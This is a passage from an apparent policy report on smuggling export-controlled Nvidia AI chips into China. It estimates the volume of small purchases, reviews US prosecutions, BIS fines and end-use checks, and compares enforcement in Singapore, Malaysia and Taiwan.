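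The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 even smaller shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, which went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

Malaysian customs officers have seized larger shipments, though these are far smaller than the totals in the biggest cases. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), officers stopped 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October 2026 and linked them to a group behind five smuggling attempts. One of those attempts, in June, involved 72 servers. At eight chips per server, the two shipments held 240 and 576 chips.

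How much small purchases add up to depends on whether a purchase means a whole scheme or a single shipment. Small schemes supply almost nothing, but small shipments could account for a much larger share, since a group that sends 30 servers at a time can move thousands of chips in a year. Some schemes clearly shipped in bulk, though. The $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China within about two months, which would be around 2,000 servers at $250,000 each.

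### What reporters found in Chinese markets

The best evidence of small sales comes from China, where trading these chips is legal and sellers have little reason to hide. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports in 2023 described sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s, some of which sellers could have stockpiled before the controls began. By 2024 brokers were selling hundreds or thousands at a time, mostly H100s, which Nvidia launched after the controls began.

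In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them. Many sold dozens of chips a month. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered complete eight-chip servers for about $300,000. A student told the newspaper he had received $600 to carry six chips through Singapore's airport. Semafor, summarising the investigation, judged that these quantities could supply small research institutions and start-ups but not a technology giant.

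A month later, Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* described a half-mile-long electronics market in Shenzhen, where one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another trader had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 chips, a deal worth $103 million according to The Decoder.

These reports allow a rough estimate of how many chips small sellers supplied. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, a typical vendor sold about 200 chips a year. Seventy vendors of that size would sell 14,000 chips a year, about a tenth of the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024. The rest of their estimate depends on sellers who move thousands. A tenth could be too low, because there may be many small sellers who don't advertise, or too high, because some of those who do advertise may have nothing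 to sell.

Online listings point to larger stocks. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites in late 2024. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips if they sold servers and 400 if they sold single cards. If the other listings were similar, about 100,000 chips would have been for sale. Grunewald and Fist warned that some listings were probably fake, and that the largest deals wouldn't appear because big buyers negotiate directly with suppliers.

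Chips sold in small numbers in Shenzhen may have left the lawful supply chain in bulk, so a laboratory that buys eight chips from a stall may be the last customer of a billion-dollar operation. In 2025 the Financial Times found that Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese black market, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of restricted hardware. Epoch AI could not tell how much of this came from the Supermicro scheme and how much from independent smugglers. Other chips leave the lawful supply chain in small lots. Vendors told Reuters that they buy surplus stock after Nvidia ships large orders to American companies, or import through firms they have registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore.

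### What Chinese universities buy

Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, so their orders are easier to count, and most are very small. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, from January 2024, covered more than 100 tenders in which state bodies obtained A100s. The Harbin Institute of Technology, already under US export restrictions, bought six A100s to train a model, and another restricted university bought one.

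The purchases continued into 2026. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Some were part of much bigger contracts. According to the group's fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), institutions often include the chips in large orders with many products and suppliers, which makes them harder for American officials to spot.

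Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (November 2026) drew on 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, bought four A800s in April, and Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September. Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan (more than $120,000). AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* found that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought another two in September, and that the notices of both purchases had since disappeared from its website.

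*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and maps 374 companies involved in the trade. About 500 of the records showed military units trying to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, though a request for chips doesn't prove that any arrived.

The quantities are very small compared with estimates of total smuggling. The 56 chips that C4ADS found amount to about 100 a year, or 0.04% of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. Even if the records included only one purchase in a hundred, institutions of this kind would be buying about 10,000 chips a year, or 4% of that estimate.

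The records also leave out a lot. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mentioned explicitly, and WorldECR (2025), a trade journal, quotes a report that many other documents involving high-end chips lack details. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, don't have to publish their orders. A count of purchases also misses chips that universities rent. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s, about what it later paid to buy a single H200.

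Some of the chips in the records may not have been smuggled. Reuters looked at ten Chinese buyers of restricted servers in early 2024 for *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, and could not tell whether the sellers had bought their stock before the ban. The United States now licenses some H200 sales to China, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under the new policy. An H200 bought by an ordinary university may be legal. Northwestern Polytechnical's H200s are harder to explain, because the university is on the Entity List and the new policy didn't lift the restrictions on listed organisations.

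### What nobody can measure

Researchers can't work out how much small purchases add up to without knowing how many small deals go undetected, and Epoch AI gives only one detection rate for the whole trade. They would also need to follow individual chips from the first sale to the final buyer, because the same chips can be part of a large order in Malaysia and a small one in Shanghai. Grunewald and Fist point out that BIS can hardly investigate inside China, and that Chinese citizens who help outside researchers risk punishment.

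Internet scans sometimes reveal chips that no document mentions. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through monitoring software that outsiders could access. Lava couldn't determine where the chips were or how they got there.

Manufacturers can trace chips more easily when they have a serial number. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally in late 2025 as a sample unit and had the customer sign an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte later made several smaller deliveries to the same customer and has asked it for an explanation.

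## What has the United States done about violations of different sizes?

American prosecutors have mostly pursued schemes worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and none of their known cases involves only a handful of AI chips. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The department didn't list the six investigations, but the cases below add up to 17 defendants if Hao Global, a company that pleaded guilty along with its owner, is counted as a defendant.

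The table is ordered from the smallest alleged value to the largest. Everything in it is an allegation except the guilty pleas and the prison sentence.

| Case | Charges announced | Quantity | Value | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 400 A100s shipped; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Illegal export, smuggling, money laundering | Four people arrested |
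| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | More than 200 H100s bought | Tens of millions of dollars | Illegal export | Two people arrested; probably one sentence of a year and a day |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | Thousands of H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Smuggling, illegal export, conspiracy | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Kelly, Zheng and English | March 2026 | 750 servers ordered, 600 of them with controlled chips | $170 million | Conspiracy to smuggle and to break export controls | Three people charged; the order fell through |
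| Greg Lui | October 2026 | Not announced; one order was for 27 servers | More than $300 million | Conspiracy, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | One person arrested |
| Supermicro | March 2026 | Thousands of servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million tied to China | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |

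The values in the table measure different things. In the Supermicro case, the $2.5 billion is the Southeast Asian buyer's total spending on servers, while the $510 million covers only late April to mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The Gatekeeper figure includes attempted exports, and the US attorney in Houston said agents had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Kelly, Zheng and English are accused of ordering $170 million of servers, but the seller never delivered them, so Janford Realtor, in the top row, may have sent more chips to China than they did.

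### The two smallest cases

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two defendants used Janford Realtor, a Tampa, Florida, company that never took part in a property deal, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They bought some of the chips from a third defendant's electronics company in Alabama. They exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

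An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's total processing performance, so the 400 chips amounted to about 126 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 0.02% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Three federal agencies still investigated, and prosecutors charged four people with crimes that each carry up to 20 years in prison.

The smallest case carries the longest possible sentence. Hon Ning Ho, who allegedly co-owned Janford, faces five export counts, three smuggling counts and ten money-laundering counts, with maximum terms that add up to 330 years. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, each defendant faced one export conspiracy count of up to 20 years and two other conspiracy counts of up to five years each, or 30 years in all, for a scheme hundreds of times larger. The maximums differ because prosecutors charged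 Ho separately for individual shipments and payments, but charged the Supermicro defendants with overall conspiracies. Judges usually let sentences for related counts run at the same time, so Ho is unlikely to receive anything close to 330 years.

The second case concerns ALX Solutions, a California company founded shortly after the October 2022 controls. The Justice Department charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. The company bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024, and said its customers were in Singapore and Japan.

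Two discrepancies exposed the scheme. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators traced shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong, including $1 million from a Chinese firm in January 2024. An American export control officer in Singapore also looked for a customer named on a $28.4 million invoice but could not find it at the address given. Agents later searched the defendants' phones.

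One person has probably gone to prison for this. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips. Federal prosecutors in the Los Angeles area handled the case, which was probably ALX because that was the only one of the six they had brought by then.

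The sentence is short compared with the 20-year maximum, but the maximum is rarely a good guide to actual sentences. Federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges without binding them, start export cases at one of two levels. A first offender who evaded "national security controls" starts at 63 to 78 months, and other first offenders start at 15 to 21 months. A year and a day is about what the lower level suggests after the usual reduction for pleading guilty. Neither starting point depends on the number of chips or their value, although the commentary on the guidelines has long let judges consider the volume of trade. Someone who illegally exports eight chips could therefore start from the same range as someone who exports eight thousand, before any money-laundering charges, for which the sums involved matter more.

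### Has anyone been charged over a handful of chips?

The United States apparently hasn't prosecuted anyone for diverting a small number of AI chips. When prosecutors unsealed the Gatekeeper case in December 2025, the US attorney called its conviction the first for diverting AI chips, so nobody had been convicted over a small quantity before then. The six investigations that the Justice Department counted in November 2026 all involve at least a few hundred chips. None of the 17 defendants resembles the student who told the Wall Street Journal that he had carried six chips through Singapore's airport.

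The smallest shipment that led to a charge seems to be the 50 H200s in the Janford case. The government is also trying to confiscate those chips, which would be worth about $1.5 million at $30,000 each. Prosecutors already knew about the larger shipments when they brought the charges, so they might not have opened a case over 50 chips alone.

The public record probably misses some enforcement in smaller cases. Customs officers can detain a parcel without announcing it, and BIS can end an inquiry with a private letter. A prosecutor might also charge a traveller with lying to customs and never mention AI chips in a press release. Still, there's no sign that anyone has gone to prison for selling a few chips.

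### How the larger cases came to light

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu used his shell company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so Lenovo's sale to a Texas company looked lawful. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. They admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about eight months, with more than $50 million in funding from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

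Agents broke up the network after one of them gained undercover access to a New Jersey warehouse. Law enforcement seized about $30 million in goods there the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Hsu agreed to cooperate in return for a possible reduction in his sentence, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smugglers had been expected to work through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He wondered how many similar schemes there were. Small schemes are harder to count, because undercover operations are expensive to run just to find someone buying two servers.

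The other two defendants, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty. A change in American policy has complicated what appears to be their trial. In June 2026 a federal judge in Houston ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about President Trump's decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China. The judge had earlier indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he reversed the order about a week after the government objected, and that he postponed the trial.

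The policy change doesn't make the earlier exports legal, but it makes it harder to convince a jury that an H200 in China is a grave danger, because the government has since approved sales of the same chip to other Chinese buyers. This could matter more in small cases. A prosecutor can point to the size and elaborate deception of a $2.5 billion scheme, but someone who sent eight H200s to an ordinary Chinese company did something the government might now license.

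In the case against Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English, the seller's own compliance review raised doubts about the order. English allegedly ordered 750 servers in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand, and signed a certificate that they weren't going to China. He paid more than $20 million towards the order. When the seller, a California hardware company, began its review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026).

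*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the group then tried to order another 500 servers and failed again. Prosecutors have the defendants' messages, including one in which Zheng tells Kelly not to mention China. A seller has reason to examine a $170 million order closely. The law also requires it to heed warning signs on a $250,000 order, but a distributor that handles hundreds of those won't usually discuss each one at length by email.

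The case of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, a supplier near Los Angeles, shows how prosecutors can combine modest orders into a large case. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a scheme that used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. About 40 orders like the 27-server order described earlier would total $300 million.

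According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors followed the 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur through a packing list. They then found an email in which one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. They also have bank records showing that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. If Lui had sent only the 27 servers, the money trail would have been much smaller.

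Inspections were central to the Supermicro case, and the defendants allegedly deceived some of the inspectors. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan office manager Steven Chang and broker Willy Sun of sending servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. In August 2025, Supermicro's own compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, a Commerce Department officer inspected the site. A recording shows Sun and others moving serial-number labels the night before, and Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the visit.

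Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His next court date is in May 2027. Chang remains in Taiwan, out of reach of US prosecutors, who haven't charged Supermicro itself.

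Most of these clues become easier to notice as a scheme grows. Large orders lead to compliance reviews and site visits, and repeated payments leave bank records. A company that places many orders also needs more people, any of whom might talk or keep incriminating messages. The ALX case is a partial exception, because an officer who visits an address and finds no such company there learns the same thing whatever the size of the order. But officers need a reason to visit, and a $28.4 million invoice is a stronger reason than a small one.

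The cases also took a long time. In the Thai case, prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, 29 months after the October 2023 order. In the Janford case, the arrests came 26 months after the alleged conspiracy began. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the smuggling of 2025 and 2026 may not lead to charges until 2028 or so. Those charges could include some small cases.

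### How BIS separates minor violations from serious ones

BIS has a lighter process for minor violations, but it judges whether a violation is minor more by the kind of mistake than by the number of chips. Most of the policy dates from the Biden administration, when Matthew Axelrod ran BIS's enforcement arm.

In a June 2022 memo, Axelrod divided companies' self-reported violations into two tracks. BIS would aim to close reports of minor or technical violations within 60 days, with either a letter saying it would take no action or a warning letter, which tells the company that BIS believes it broke the rules but won't penalise it this time. If a violation looked serious, BIS would assign an agent and a lawyer to investigate. Axelrod also promised larger fines for serious cases, and settlements without fines for cases in the middle, where a company might have to train its staff or accept an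 outside audit.

A January 2024 memo made it easier to report minor violations. Companies could combine several into one quarterly report and submit a short account instead of a full one. BIS also stopped recommending that they search five years of records for similar mistakes. Axelrod wanted his agents to spend less time on paperwork errors and more on serious violations. BIS put much of this into its regulations in September 2024.

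BIS treats a violation as minor when it has no aggravating factors. Typical examples are a missing record, or a shipment under one licence exception that would have been legal under another. The aggravating factors include intent, concealment by managers, and harm to the purpose of the controls, which depends on how sensitive the goods are and where they went. Mislabelling a lawful shipment of 5,000 H100s to Germany could therefore be a minor violation, while sending one H100 to Shanghai without a licence probably isn't, because the controls are mainly about advanced chips going to China. BIS could still close the Shanghai case with a warning.

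The process also depends on companies reporting their own violations. An established distributor that discovers it shipped a server to the wrong customer may well do so, because disclosure halves the starting point for a fine. Since 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Someone running a shell company has no incentive to report and relies on BIS never finding out, so the lenient treatment of minor violations does little to help the typical small smuggler.

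### What a fine for a few chips might be

The September 2024 rule also changed the penalty guidelines, which BIS uses to choose a fine below the legal maximum. The guidelines first ask whether the case is "egregious", a judgement based mainly on intent, management's awareness and the harm done. They then ask whether the company reported the violation itself. For a single violation, the starting points work out like this, using the $374,474 legal maximum from January 2025:

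| Type of case | One $30,000 chip | A $3 million shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | Up to $15,000 | Up to $1.5 million |
| Not egregious, not self-reported | Up to $30,000 | Up to $3 million |
| Egregious, self-reported | Up to $187,237 | Up to $3 million |
| Egregious, not self-reported | Up to $374,474 | Up to $6 million |

A finding that the case is egregious doubles the maximum starting point for the fine on the $3 million shipment and multiplies it by about twelve for the single chip. So a small seller who made an honest mistake risks a fine of roughly the value of the sale, while one who knew the chip was going to China risks a fine that could close the business.

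The 2024 change lowered the starting point for penalties on small violations and raised it for large ones. Under the older guidelines, a schedule set the starting point for non-egregious violations that BIS discovered. A $30,000 export started at $50,000, and every violation worth $170,000 or more started at $250,000. The penalty for illegally shipping $3 million of chips in one transaction could therefore have started at less than a tenth of the chips' value. BIS removed the $250,000 cap because it thought low starting points didn't reflect how serious some large violations were.

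BIS doesn't always fine small violators. In 2024 it settled a case against Indiana University, which had exported genetically modified fruit flies without licences, and imposed conditions but no fine. No similar AI chip case is public. BIS doesn't normally publish its warning letters, so nobody outside the government can say how many people who sold a few chips have received one.

### The largest fines

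BIS's biggest recent penalties went to established companies, and neither was for AI chips. Cadence Design Systems agreed to a $95 million settlement with BIS, which made up most of the bureau's fines in fiscal year 2025, and also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. It admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university whose supercomputers the US government believes support simulations of nuclear explosions. Gerut reports that in February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million for sending $126 million of it to China through a Korean subsidiary.

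The Applied Materials fine was exactly twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum for large transactions. BIS had often settled for much less. The Justice Department says Commerce's penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it does not give the totals or the periods it compared. Two very large settlements could account for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence of how small sellers are treated.

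If BIS had fined Janford at the same rate as Applied Materials, and the $3.89 million was the value of the chips, the fine would have been about $7.8 million. Collecting it would have been difficult. The US attorney in Houston said that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources", and the same is probably true of most shell companies. A fine works against a company that has money, a reputation and a future need for export licences. With a front company, the government has to find and prosecute the people behind it, which costs much more per chip.

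This leaves a gap in enforcement against small smugglers in particular. BIS can impose a civil fine easily because it doesn't need to prove intent, but the smuggler may never pay. A criminal case can put someone in prison, but it takes a limited pool of agents and prosecutors a year or more.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS is still small for the job, though its budget is growing. It had been getting about $191 million a year for all its work, including licensing and writing rules. Congress has since added $44 million, partly for enforcement staff and export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to Gerut. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce working on export controls.

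The officers abroad matter most for small purchases, because nobody in the United States may ever notice a small buyer in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. In 2025 BIS had six export control officers in Asia, a region that includes several of the world's busiest ports. Besides AI chips, they have to check aircraft parts, machine tools, chemicals and anything else that might go to a forbidden user.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, across all products and countries. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took about 280,000 AI chips to China in 2025. Even if every check had been on an AI chip buyer in Asia, BIS would have made fewer than seven checks per thousand smuggled chips. The rate for all AI chips exported to Asia must be far lower, because lawful exports to the region were larger than the smuggled total and most checks were on other goods. The exact rate can't be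 calculated, because BIS doesn't publish the number of checks on AI chips, and trade statistics record the value of computers in broad categories, not the number of controlled chips inside them.

BIS also needs far more visits per chip to check small buyers than large ones. In June 2025, its officers visited Megaspeed, the buyer of at least 136,000 chips, and interviewed its chief executive in one trip. Checking a thousand companies that had each bought one eight-chip server would take a thousand visits, more than half of BIS's worldwide total for a year, and would cover only 8,000 chips. Even if BIS doubled its checks, it could visit only a small proportion of such buyers.

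Even a visit doesn't prove that a buyer is keeping its chips, as the Supermicro case suggests. Small buyers can be easier to check properly, since an officer can compare the serial numbers of eight chips with the invoice in an hour. But the chips might still leave the next day. BIS would have to return to find out, and it has little reason to make a second visit for one server while thousands are unaccounted for elsewhere.

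## How strictly do other governments act?

Other governments mostly act less strictly than the United States, because few of them have made it a crime to send an AI chip to China. Once a chip is abroad, BIS depends heavily on police and customs officers in the places it passes through, and those officers can only enforce local laws. None of the governments below has set a minimum quantity in its rules on AI chips, but every case they have publicised involved dozens of servers.

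| Place | Is it an offence to send an AI chip to China? | Smallest known action |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Not in itself, but lying to the supplier about the final user is fraud | Charges over 41 deals, averaging about 22 servers each |
| Malaysia | Yes, if the exporter needed a permit and didn't get one, but it is unclear who needs one | Customs officers seized 30 servers at an airport |
| Taiwan | Not yet, though a ban is planned | Charges over 74 servers, plus 56 that never left |
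| Hong Kong | Not under the American rules | None publicly known |
| Mainland China | Importing and reselling are legal if the importer pays tax | Customs checks at ports, with no published quantities |

### Singapore

Singapore's own export controls follow international agreements and United Nations sanctions, neither of which includes the American limits on AI chips. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. The government had taken the same position in April 2025, when it warned in Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025) that it would act against companies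 that used fraud or dishonesty to evade export controls they were subject to.

Prosecutors therefore have to show that somebody lied. In February 2025 they charged three men with making false statements to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and soon afterwards valued the servers at about $390 million. The suppliers had sent the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Yong's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off and was part of a wider probe of 22 people and companies.

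In July 2026 prosecutors expanded the case by charging four companies, three of them in the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026), the group's chief executive and two colleagues conspired over 15 months to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user. Police also barred the sale of a S$55 million house. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* adds that a fourth defendant allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out.

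In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of one of two companies that bought servers from Aperia. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the two companies bought 917 servers, worth more than $100 million, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The average transaction was about 22 servers, or 180 chips if each server held eight, which counts as small in this report. The average price was about $109,000 per server, less than half the usual price of a server with eight H100s, so some of the servers may have held weaker chips or none. The authorities haven't claimed that every server contained Nvidia chips.

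Prosecutors brought a separate charge for each of the 41 transactions, so each modest purchase is an alleged offence in its own right. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors could have treated the purchases as a single scheme, as American prosecutors did with the Supermicro defendants. No court has yet ruled on the charges, more than 21 months after the first were brought. The director and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

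A false statement to a supplier could be fraud whether it concerns one server or 900. But prosecutors need evidence that the buyer made one, and large suppliers are more likely than a local shop to ask for it in writing. Singapore's customs officers can't help much, because most of the chips sold to customers there never enter the country. Yong reports that customers in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Companies invoice through Singapore for goods that go elsewhere, so investigators have to work from emails, invoices and bank records.

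### Malaysia

Malaysia's written rules go further. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that "all exports" of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, as would shipments that only pass through the country. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) gives no minimum quantity.

The announcement rests on a narrower law, a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers goods not on the country's control list. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that the clause requires notice only if the exporter knows or suspects that the chips may help someone develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction. On that reading, someone who sends eight H100s to a Chinese online retailer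 doesn't have to notify anyone. The firm wasn't sure whether MITI would insist on notice for every shipment anyway.

An exporter who must give notice emails an assessment form to the ministry at least 30 days ahead, and officials reply whether a permit is necessary, according to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*. Anyone who deliberately skips this step risks up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (roughly $2.5 million). The maximum penalties are the same for one chip as for ten thousand.

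Officials can't easily tell when someone has skipped it. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, so it has no list of imports to compare with the chips still in the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December 2026. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

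Johari's statements in November show that his ministry had little evidence of re-exports. On 12 November he said some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later he said he had seen no documents showing this and that officials would look for the customs paperwork, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

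Malaysia now plans a law that would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. Johari said that 55 of the 117 approved data centres had begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The duty to report chips would cover only those under American controls, and the government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

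Import figures would help detect large diversions. If a data centre reports 10,000 chips and inspectors find 4,000, somebody would have to account for the rest. Electricity figures would help much less. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips at a site from its power use, and small diversions are even harder to detect this way. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so removing one from a 100-megawatt data centre would change its consumption by about 0.01%. The law also wouldn't apply to a reseller who buys two servers and never runs a data centre.

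Malaysian customs officers have had more success at the airport, where they seized 30 servers in October 2026. That seizure is the clearest evidence that any government in the region stops shipments of a few hundred chips. It's less clear how officers would treat someone carrying two cards in hand luggage, because Malaysia has publicised no such case.

### Taiwan

Taiwan assembles many of the world's AI servers, but as of early December 2026 it was not a crime there to send one to China without permission. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act punishes illegal exports of strategic goods to restricted destinations with up to five years in prison. For China, though, the restrictions cover only 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, a list the government chose in order to protect Taiwanese industry from competition, according to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN.

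In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung nevertheless charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* calls this the island's first known crackdown on the trade. The manager was charged with forgery and breach of trust. As in Singapore, prosecutors had to build the case on deception.

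ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong with help from a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan. Another 56 servers never left Taiwan. At eight chips each, the 74 servers held 592 chips. The case is small compared with the American charges against Supermicro employees, which involve thousands of servers, but Taiwanese prosecutors asked for the maximum of five years for four of the defendants. The only prison sentence known from the American cases is a year and a day.

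According to the prosecutors' document, Nvidia also has to review every sale of high-end servers strictly, but company staff have to visit the customer only when the order is for more than eight servers. This is a duty on companies and doesn't make smaller diversions any more lawful. However, the most demanding check begins only at nine servers, or about 72 chips, so suppliers know less about customers who buy fewer.

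Taiwan plans to close the gap in its law by adding AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime. Economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin described the plan in October 2026 but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. UDN's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸* reports that a bill from ruling-party lawmakers goes further. It would punish unlicensed chip exports to China, including those sent through a third country, with up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to NT$10 million (roughly $300,000). As reported so far, neither proposal sets a minimum quantity.

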